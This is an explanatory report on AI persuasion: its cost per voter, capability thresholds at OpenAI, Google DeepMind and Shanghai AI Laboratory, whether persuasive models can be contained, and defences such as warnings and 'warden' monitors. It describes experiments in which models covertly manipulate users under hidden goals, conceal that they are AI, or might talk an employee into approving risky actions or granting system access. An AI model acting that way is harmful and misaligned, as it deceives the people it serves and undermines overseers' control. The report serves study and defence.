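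### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of persuading one voter. They tried three ways of getting people to chat with an AI and compared them with unskippable YouTube advertisements. For each method, they divided the cost of one contact by the expected effect a month later. A chat with someone recruited through Prolific cost $2.39, so with a 5-point effect, one persuaded voter cost $2.39 ÷ 0.05, or about $48. Simon cites their estimates as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap.

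However, Chen and colleagues' comparison assumes that chats would be just as effective in ordinary life as in their experiment, while advertisements would keep only 1% of their experimental effect. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they asked, and the median was 14%. The last column shows the costs recalculated with 14% for both methods.

| Method | Cost per contact | Published cost per persuaded voter | Cost if both keep 14% of their effect |
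|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chat, through an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chat, through an advertisement on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chat, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

Applying the same discount to chats and advertisements may understate the effect of chats, since someone who chooses to chat is at least paying attention. But even if the chats kept their full effect, the cheapest chats would cost $48 per persuaded voter, almost seven times as much as an advertisement at the experts' median. To match the advertisement, a chat would need an effect of about 33 points after a month instead of 5. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones in this study, but no AISI experiment has found a lasting effect close to that size.

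Also, these "voters" came to support a tuition policy, and changing which candidate someone votes for may be harder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both of their assumptions about real-world effects are uncertain, and they call for better estimates.

It is also hard to get enough people to talk to the chatbot. Only 73 (0.9%) of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Prolific is cheaper but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to persuade about 5,500 voters.

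### When people are already talking to a chatbot

The sceptics' argument is strongest for a campaign that has to approach strangers, and weaker when people start the conversation themselves. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers would not need to buy anyone's attention.

Even a tiny effect would matter on that scale. In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, the estimated effect was about 1 percentage point, though the true effect could be zero. A 1-point effect among 100 million users would change the positions of about a million people, roughly 18 times as many as in the Meta calculation above. A campaign couldn't do this alone, because it doesn't control the chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions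 their models will argue for.

Getting people's attention is also less of an obstacle when a persuader needs only a few successes. A swindler who sends a million messages and gets replies from 1% of people has 10,000 conversations, and could profit even if 9,990 of them fail. An employee who supervises an AI system reads its messages as part of the job, so a model trying to get a risky action approved would already have the employee's attention. Tadepalli's evidence is about politics and social media, and low reply rates to campaign texts are weak evidence about fraud or the supervision of AI systems.

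## What limits have developers and regulators set on persuasion?

Developers and regulators have mostly set limits on AI persuasion without specifying what test result would show that a model had crossed one. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation the same year, and the European Union's code of practice also covers it. Existing experiments suggest that models have passed the lower limits but can't test the highest ones.

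### How a capability threshold works

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has promised, or a regulator requires, stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer describes the level in advance and then tests each new model against it.

In a recent example from cybersecurity, OpenAI decided in August 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by monitoring Astra whenever it used tools and keeping many training and testing runs on hold until they met stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and the company released it in September with stronger protections against harmful hacking.

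Testers can check a hacking threshold fairly directly, because an attack on a computer system either works or fails. A persuasion test produces an average with a margin of error, so the result may be inconclusive. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at an effect of 15 points (an invented figure). A model with a 95% interval of 17 to 21 has crossed it. A model with an interval of 8 to 12 has stayed below it, at least with the instructions and audience in that test. If the interval is 12 to 18, testers can't tell whether the model has crossed the threshold.

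OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. A developer that applied the same rule to persuasion would have to either run experiments large enough to give a clear answer or add the safeguards anyway. It would first need to set a numerical threshold, and OpenAI has not published one for persuasion.

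### OpenAI's four levels

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to track four risks, including persuasion. It defined each level of persuasion risk by the kind of human persuasion a model could match, reasoning that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort and that a model could supply it at almost no cost. Release depended on the level a model reached with its safeguards in place.

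| Level | What the model's persuasion can match or achieve | What OpenAI could do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person | Release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Convincing "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest | Stop developing it |

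Experiments can test whether a model reaches the Medium level, and models have reached it. In AISI's 2026 study, AI was 8.2 points more persuasive than random laypeople. It also beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers, but the scale has no level for expert persuaders, so a model could out-argue every debater in the study and still count as Medium. These results alone would not have stopped a release under the 2023 rules.

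The High level is much harder to test. Researchers could compare a model's arguments with a famous politician's speeches, but a national leader's influence also depends on fame, trust, an organisation and years of work. Researchers can't randomly assign countries to have such a leader. OpenAI's scale also measures how persuasive a model's content is, not how many people it reaches. A model only slightly more persuasive than a typical person might affect an election if it talked with millions of voters.

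The evidence falls far short of the "almost anyone" in the Critical level. In AISI's study, about half of the people who opposed a policy still did not support it after talking with the AI, and supporting a policy isn't usually against a person's interests. In the donation experiment, people could give up at most £1. For a proper test, researchers would have to try to persuade people to do something that harms them, which would be unethical if the harm were serious.

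### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. The new version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems it poses needed solutions from society as a whole. The company would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, guidelines for model behavior, and investigations of misuse.

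To qualify for tracking, a risk now has to meet five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. The harm was not already possible with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale and cost.
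5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

OpenAI did not discuss each of these criteria for persuasion, but it specifically mentioned severity. No experiment links a 10-point change in a survey rating to thousands of deaths. Propaganda and fraud existed long before 2021, but cheap personal conversations with millions of people did not, so persuasion could arguably meet the fourth criterion. Most changes in opinion fade, but the effects of a stolen password or a lost election can be irreversible.

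The severity criterion can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI used a similar one in 2023, when it included persuasion among its risk categories. It defined a catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". It also described the categories as "tripwires" for catastrophes. Persuasion fits that purpose better than it fits the severity criterion, since it can be one step in a larger disaster without directly causing thousands of deaths. For example, a model could talk an employee into giving it access to a secure system.

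Part of this concern remains in the 2025 version. OpenAI lists "long-range autonomy" as an area for further research and defines it to include successful social engineering when a task requires it. The definition covers a model that manipulates people while carrying out a cyberattack, for example, but not a company that uses a model to sway voters.

Critics, including Zvi Mowshowitz, objected to the change. His *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but argues that OpenAI still has its own responsibility, and points to the old Critical level. The objection is strong for that level, because a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests would clearly be dangerous. It is weaker for the Medium level, which describes persuasion that campaigners and advertisers can already hire people to do. OpenAI could have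 dropped the lower levels and kept the highest as a warning.

There is also a practical argument for OpenAI's decision. One safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is hard to test before release. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told the magazine that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI still bases its approach on the April 2025 version of its framework. In August 2026 the company said it would revise the framework, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security, not persuasion.

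### Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a *critical capability level* for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025), five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes critical capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes extra precautions.

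The level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) called the level "exploratory", but version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still includes harmful manipulation among the misuse risks.

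An experiment would have to repeatedly find a large effect on decisions that matter to show that a model had crossed this level. The definition doesn't specify how large an effect "substantially" requires. Google's main evidence comes from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Topics such as finance and health can involve high stakes, but the money and products in these experiments were mostly imaginary. The experiments show that the model could steer such choices, but they don't show that it could get people to risk their savings or their health.

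In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it found no evidence that the model was better at manipulation than earlier ones, but the threshold doesn't depend on a comparison with earlier models. If each model were slightly better than the last, every comparison could show no significant difference even though a later model had crossed the threshold. Testing each new model against the same fixed limit would avoid this problem.

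### Anthropic and the European rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to safeguards for dangerous capabilities, but the October 2024 version set no threshold for persuasion, so no experiment could show that a model had crossed one. Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky, but considered the capability too poorly understood for a commitment.

The EU's AI Act applies to all of these companies. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban limits what a system does to people, however persuasive the underlying model is. To show a violation, investigators would need evidence about a particular system, including what it did and what harm it caused or was likely to cause, and a general persuasion score would not be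 enough.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the models themselves and lists harmful manipulation as a "systemic risk". Fortune reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament feared a draft had downgraded manipulation, but the final version kept it as a systemic risk. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the code. It lets each developer decide what level of risk is acceptable, so it doesn't set a number either.

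OpenAI therefore brought persuasion back into its published commitments with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the European code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The framework defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. It counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm, a lower threshold than in the *Preparedness Framework*.

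OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for hacking, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, so no test result can show that a model has crossed a tier for manipulation. It also estimates the probability and severity of harm from the other three risks, but not yet from manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory".

OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release often works better against these risks than testing it beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, because patterns of use might help identify who is misusing a model, which a persuasion score can't do. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, and it usually can't see whether an operation changed its targets' minds. Monitoring is therefore a poor way to measure how well manipulation works, which a capability threshold depends on.

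The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts writes with the backing of about 30 countries, informs policy but doesn't set a threshold. It treats manipulation and influence operations as forms of malicious use, as Dementaviciute and colleagues note. In the 2026 edition, the experts concluded that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments, and that people already use AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. They published this in February, before AISI reported that AI had beaten champion debaters.

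### The Shanghai tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than the American companies in judging models on persuasion tests. With the safety organisation Concordia AI, it developed a framework that sets two kinds of limit. A model that crosses a *yellow line* needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a *red line*, its developer should suspend development, release or both.

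*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) reports tests of covert persuasion in which 8,913 people each discussed three of nine topics with a model. The topics included nuclear energy, self-driving cars, banning disposable plastic and using AI to help judges decide sentences. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after the discussion. The researchers told the models to pose as helpful assistants while secretly pushing people towards the opposite view.

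A conversation counted as a success if the participant's rating moved in the intended direction at all. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Moved as intended | Did not move | Moved the other way | Reported average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 2.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 2.36 |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 26.7% | 19.0% | 2.08 |
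| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 31.3% | 25.2% | 1.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 31.1% | 27.8% | 1.83 |

The laboratory placed most models in the yellow zone because of their influence on people, and none in the red zone. But its success rates are probably too high, because it did not subtract the change in a control group. The models tried to raise ratings that started at 5 or below and lower those that started at 6 or above, so the usual drift of extreme ratings towards the middle counted as success. This drift should affect all the models about equally, so the gap between Claude's and Qwen's success rates is more reliable than either rate.

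The reported average shifts can't include every conversation. Only 41.1% of Qwen's conversations moved people in the intended direction. Even if nobody had moved the other way, those people would have had to move about 4.5 points on average to produce an overall average of 1.83. The standard deviation would then be at least 2.2, but the laboratory reports 1.42.

The averages probably include only people who moved as intended. If so, and if everyone who moved the other way moved by just 1 point, the average for all of Claude's conversations would be:

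*0.631 × 2.36 − 0.146 × 1 = 1.34 points*

That equals about 15 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The same calculation gives 0.47 points for Qwen, or about 5 on the 0-to-100 scale. Larger moves in the wrong direction would reduce both figures, as would subtracting the drift that a control group would have shown.

An update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, but only on simulated voters. The models moved the voter's opinion as intended in 82.2% to 98.8% of conversations. In a second test, which measured how the voter would vote, they succeeded 65.3% to 94.4% of the time. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate in the first test and the highest in the second, and the rank correlation between the two tests' success rates is only about 0.1. A warning line based on one test could therefore flag different models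 than a line based on the other.

These figures don't show that models have become more persuasive to people since 2025, because simulated voters may be easier to persuade than real ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the high success rates partly to language models' tendency to comply. When they trained two small Qwen models to resist persuasion, the average shift in those models' opinions fell by 62% and 49%. The persuaders were no less capable, so a model could fall below a warning line simply because the testers had chosen a simulated voter that was harder to persuade.

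## Can persuasive capability still be contained?

Persuasive capability probably can't be contained at the level models have already reached, because anyone can download a model that persuades well and nobody can recall the copies. But governments and companies can still limit how people use such models, hold back stronger ones and control who gets to contact the public. Researchers have also tested several ways to protect people. The ones that worked reduced the effect by about 25% to 60%, but many need the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot.

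### The case that it is too late

The argument that persuasive capability can't be contained rests on several claims. Each is at least partly true, but together they support a narrower conclusion. Models on public sale already out-persuade experts in written chats. Training can make a small open-weight model as persuasive as a much larger one. Developers can't recall weights after publishing them, and the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. The skill that changes minds also makes a chatbot useful, so developers can't easily remove it.

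All six models that beat the champion debaters were closed, so their developers can still change them, monitor how customers use them or withdraw them. This result alone therefore doesn't show that persuasive capability can no longer be contained.

Evidence about open models matters more. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, two of the five chatbots, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B, had open weights. The five did not differ significantly in how well they steered people towards sponsored books, but with about 80 people per model in each condition, the experiment could have missed a gap of 15 percentage points. In AISI's political experiments, a small Llama model was as persuasive as an early version of GPT-4o when a reward model chose the Llama model's replies, but that reward model was a version of GPT-4o. Neither study compared an open model with expert persuaders.

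Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in general ability between open and closed models. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

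Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public tests may therefore understate the gap. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would also make the true gap longer.

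Even so, open models have probably caught up with the ones that beat the debaters. AISI finished those experiments on 13 May 2026. By Raschka's measure of general capability, two downloadable models, Ergo and Kimi, now score higher than any public model AISI could have tested. No public closed model matched Ergo until June or Kimi until September.

They may not be more persuasive, though, because AISI found only a weak link between scale and persuasiveness among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways. None of these estimates measures the gap in persuasion, which could be shorter than three months or longer than ten.

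Few dispute that releasing a model for download is permanent, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it irreversible. A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy.

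Some researchers would control the hardware instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software, which spreads as easily as any file, and argues that governments should focus on the machines that run AI. This could work for models that need a data centre, but it would do less to contain persuasion, because a model as small as AISI's Llama can run on a laptop.

A chatbot that can quickly find many relevant facts is useful for homework or a medical question, and the same skill lets it change people's minds. A developer can keep that skill and still train the model to refuse some uses of it.

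In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an expanded version of their earlier conspiracy study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told four leading models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and belief in the theories rose by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2 could therefore still persuade people but usually didn't argue for falsehoods, a restraint that is dependable only while the developer controls the weights.

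Some persuasive skill may also have little to do with usefulness. AISI's reward model made the Llama models more persuasive mostly without adding factual claims. A developer who doesn't train a model with such a reward model may give up very little that ordinary users want.

The evidence indicates that nobody can now stop a determined group from running a chatbot that is about as persuasive in written chat as the leading closed models of 2025. It is still possible to control what people do with such chatbots, what developers release next and whom a chatbot can reach.

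### Limiting use, future models and access

Containing a capability means keeping people from having it, whereas limiting its use means making some uses illegal, expensive or easy to detect. No society has contained human persuasion, but most have laws against fraud and false advertising, which can apply whatever tools the offender uses. A company that secretly slants its chatbot has an address and assets that a court can reach, but such laws do much less against foreign governments and anonymous criminals.

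Developers can also hold back future models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that they should base each release decision on testable safety criteria, and should not release a model at all if they can't do so safely. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* proposes keeping only the most capable tier of models closed. With less capable models, people would keep the benefits of open weights, such as running a model privately, adapting it to a neglected language or auditing it independently.

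*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions alone move the danger somewhere less visible, because users turn to less transparent suppliers. Poorer countries also come to depend on a few foreign companies. Raschka's figures give this argument some support. The best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one, so a purely American restriction would leave the stronger model available. The paper still supports restrictions when they are combined with other measures, and it recommends rules on releasing models, safety tests before release, and controls on hardware.

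Withholding models because they are too persuasive has two problems. Developers would need to know what test result justifies it, and the leading developers have not set a numerical threshold. A company could also still use a model it withheld. If that model were much more persuasive than anything available to the public, the company would have an advantage that its critics and competitors couldn't match.

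A persuasive model also has to reach people, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues expect identity checks on platforms and messaging services to become stricter as AI improves. These checks can work against both open and closed models because they don't depend on whose computer runs the model. But they don't protect people who seek out a chatbot themselves, or people on a platform whose owner is the persuader. Stricter checks would also make it harder to speak anonymously. The researchers suggest that limiting access to people could be a barrier, but they did not test how well it works.

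### Measures that protect the audience

Other measures try to weaken a persuasive conversation while it is happening, or to make persuasive models harder to build.

| Measure | Who could apply it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on message length and speed | Platforms and companies that host chatbots | Persuaders who run their own service |
| Accuracy requirements | Developers, and companies that write a chatbot's instructions | Persuaders who control the instructions or weights, or who mislead with true facts |
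| Disclosure that the speaker is an AI | Developers and companies that run chatbots | Most political chats, because people already know |
| Disclosure of the chatbot's purpose | Companies and campaigns, if regulators require it | Persuaders who ignore the law |
| General warnings about AI persuasion | Governments, schools and platforms | Possibly shopping and other everyday advice |
| A second model that warns the user | Users, employers and makers of browsers | Conversations that the second model can't read |
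| Withholding training data | Researchers and companies that hold it | Groups that can afford to collect their own |

### Shorter, slower and more accurate messages

Limits on length and speed cost AISI's AI its lead over the coached debaters, but removed only about 30% of its persuasive effect.

Such limits would also annoy ordinary users, who would have to wait a minute and a half even for simple requests like a recipe. A platform could avoid this by applying them only to political accounts. But a slowed AI can still hold thousands of conversations at once, so a campaign using one would still reach more people than human persuaders could.

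An accuracy requirement is more selective. The table shows GPT-4o's results when Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate arguments about conspiracy theories, alongside results from an earlier experiment without this instruction.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly false claims when arguing for a theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Rise in belief when arguing for a theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
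| Fall in belief when arguing against a theory | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |

The instruction made the model much less persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories, but not significantly less persuasive when it argued against them. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, so other differences between them could have contributed, but the drop in persuasion for the theories is large.

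Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model did not follow its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to support a theory, it made no real attempt and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it kept 64% of its original effect. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

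Requiring accuracy would probably reduce persuasion less on ordinary political questions, where both sides have plenty of true facts to use. It would still be worthwhile there, because people would come away with fewer false beliefs even if their opinions changed just as much.

### Labels and warnings

Labeling a message as AI-written seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw a label saying that an AI wrote it, some saw a label saying that a human expert did, and some saw no label. The messages changed people's views by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

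The AI label tested in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one that saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. Yet Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this same disclosure since 2 August 2026, obliging providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI.

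The rule can still help where people would otherwise assume they were talking to a human, as on the telephone. Gausen and colleagues argue that the model itself should answer honestly there when asked whether it is an AI, because a company that builds a product on the model can leave out an on-screen label. Models told to hide that they are AI rarely answer honestly, but developers could train them to, or add a filter that recognises the question and corrects the answer.

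Disclosing the chatbot's purpose works better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a notice that quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. The notice halved persuasion. It also made participants see the campaign's methods as less acceptable and support stronger penalties for the campaign. Campaigns have good reason not to disclose this voluntarily, so regulators would have to require the notice and check it against the chatbot's real instructions.

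People can be given a general warning about AI persuasion without the persuader's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a persuasive chatbot about politics, some participants read a few sentences saying that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. The warnings reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

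The size of the reduction is less certain than that interval suggests. The 48% comes from averaging percentages across topics. Measured in points, the warnings reduced the change by 2.1, only about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change among people who saw no warning. The two methods weight the topics differently, so neither figure is definitive. The experiments also had no neutral chat for comparison, so some of the 8.4 points may be the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle, which a warning can't prevent. In that case, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

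Warnings may help less with shopping, since they made no clear difference in the book experiment. People who ask a chatbot for a recommendation may see little reason to resist it, especially if they would enjoy the sponsored book as much as another book.

People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day. A warning that makes them doubt everything a chatbot says could weaken good persuasion too, such as a conversation that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to future research.

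### A second model that warns the user

A more active form of protection is a second AI that reads the conversation and warns the user about manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people. Each person discussed four decisions with an AI: whom to hire, where to invest, which strategy to present to a company's board and how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate. In half of the experiment's conditions, a "warden" model could send the user private advice but could not block or change anything the first AI wrote.

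The manipulative AI succeeded in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points for three of the decisions. For hiring, it was 19 points, which could be due to chance.

The warden in this experiment was an older and weaker model than the manipulator. In simulated conversations, where a language model played the user, the manipulator succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with the weakest wardens and 10.8% with the strongest. If this holds for people, users could get most of the protection without a warden as capable as the manipulator. However, Wachowiak and colleagues found that individual simulated users predicted human decisions poorly.

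The warden's main drawback is false alarms. For example, it sometimes treated an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. When the AI was honest, the warden reduced the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points.

Whether a warden does more good than harm therefore depends on how common manipulation is. Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative. The table shows the results of applying the same success and error rates to 1,000 conversations as the share of manipulative conversations changes.

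| Manipulative conversations out of 1,000 | Bad decisions prevented | Good decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 175 | 43 |
| 200 | 70 | 69 |
| 100 | 35 | 77 |
| 10 | 4 | 85 |

If every bad decision matters equally, the warden's benefits and harms balance when about one conversation in five is manipulative. The real share is probably much lower for most people. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

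But the mistakes are not equally serious. Some people whom the warden made too cautious offered the coding assistant a few files instead of a whole folder, while someone who falls for a manipulative investment adviser could lose their savings. If preventing one bad decision were worth spoiling ten good ones, the warden would do more good than harm if more than about 2.4% of conversations were manipulative. Wardens therefore make most sense where manipulation is likely or very harmful, such as in messages from strangers about money, or for employees who approve an AI system's riskier actions.

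*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation. At set points, the chatbot used manipulative techniques such as flattering the user or favouring a brand. Simple alerts, shown as soon as the tool detected a technique, reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%.

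Three other versions of the tool explained the techniques beforehand, made users write a response, or did both. None had a significant effect, but with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Participants could flag replies that seemed manipulative, and 80% never flagged one correctly. The simple alerts did not improve the flagging, even though people who saw them followed fewer of the recommendations. People may not need to identify a technique to become more careful about what they accept.

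A warden that watches private conversations could also expose them to another company, so Poonsiriwong and colleagues used an open-weight model that could eventually run on the user's own device. Open weights can therefore help defenders as well as persuaders. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, so whoever writes its instructions could steer users by choosing which arguments it flags as suspicious.

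### Withholding training data

AISI has a policy of not sharing transcripts with third parties, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published only 24 of the 18,978 conversations from the study with the champion debaters, along with measurements computed from the rest. The policy exists, they write, because transcripts often contain personal data and because transcripts linked to persuasion results could help someone train a model to persuade.

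How much protection this provides depends on what it would cost to collect similar data. AISI paid participants in its 2026 experiments about £12 an hour. At that rate, the 56,283 conversations behind its reward model, at nine minutes each, would cost about £100,000, not counting the time for questions or the recruitment website's fees. That could stop a small group with little money but not a government or a large company. A company with a popular chatbot could also ask its own users what they thought before and after a conversation.

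The policy also doesn't apply to other researchers' data. Costello and colleagues, for example, let anyone browse the conversations from their first experiment, including those in which the model argued for conspiracy theories.

Because AISI withholds the transcripts, outsiders can't check how its software counted the factual claims in most conversations, or look for other reasons why the AI was persuasive. They also can't use the transcripts to improve wardens, which need realistic examples of both honest and misleading persuasion. AISI could partly solve this by running other researchers' analyses itself and sharing only the results, much as it already publishes measurements without the conversations.
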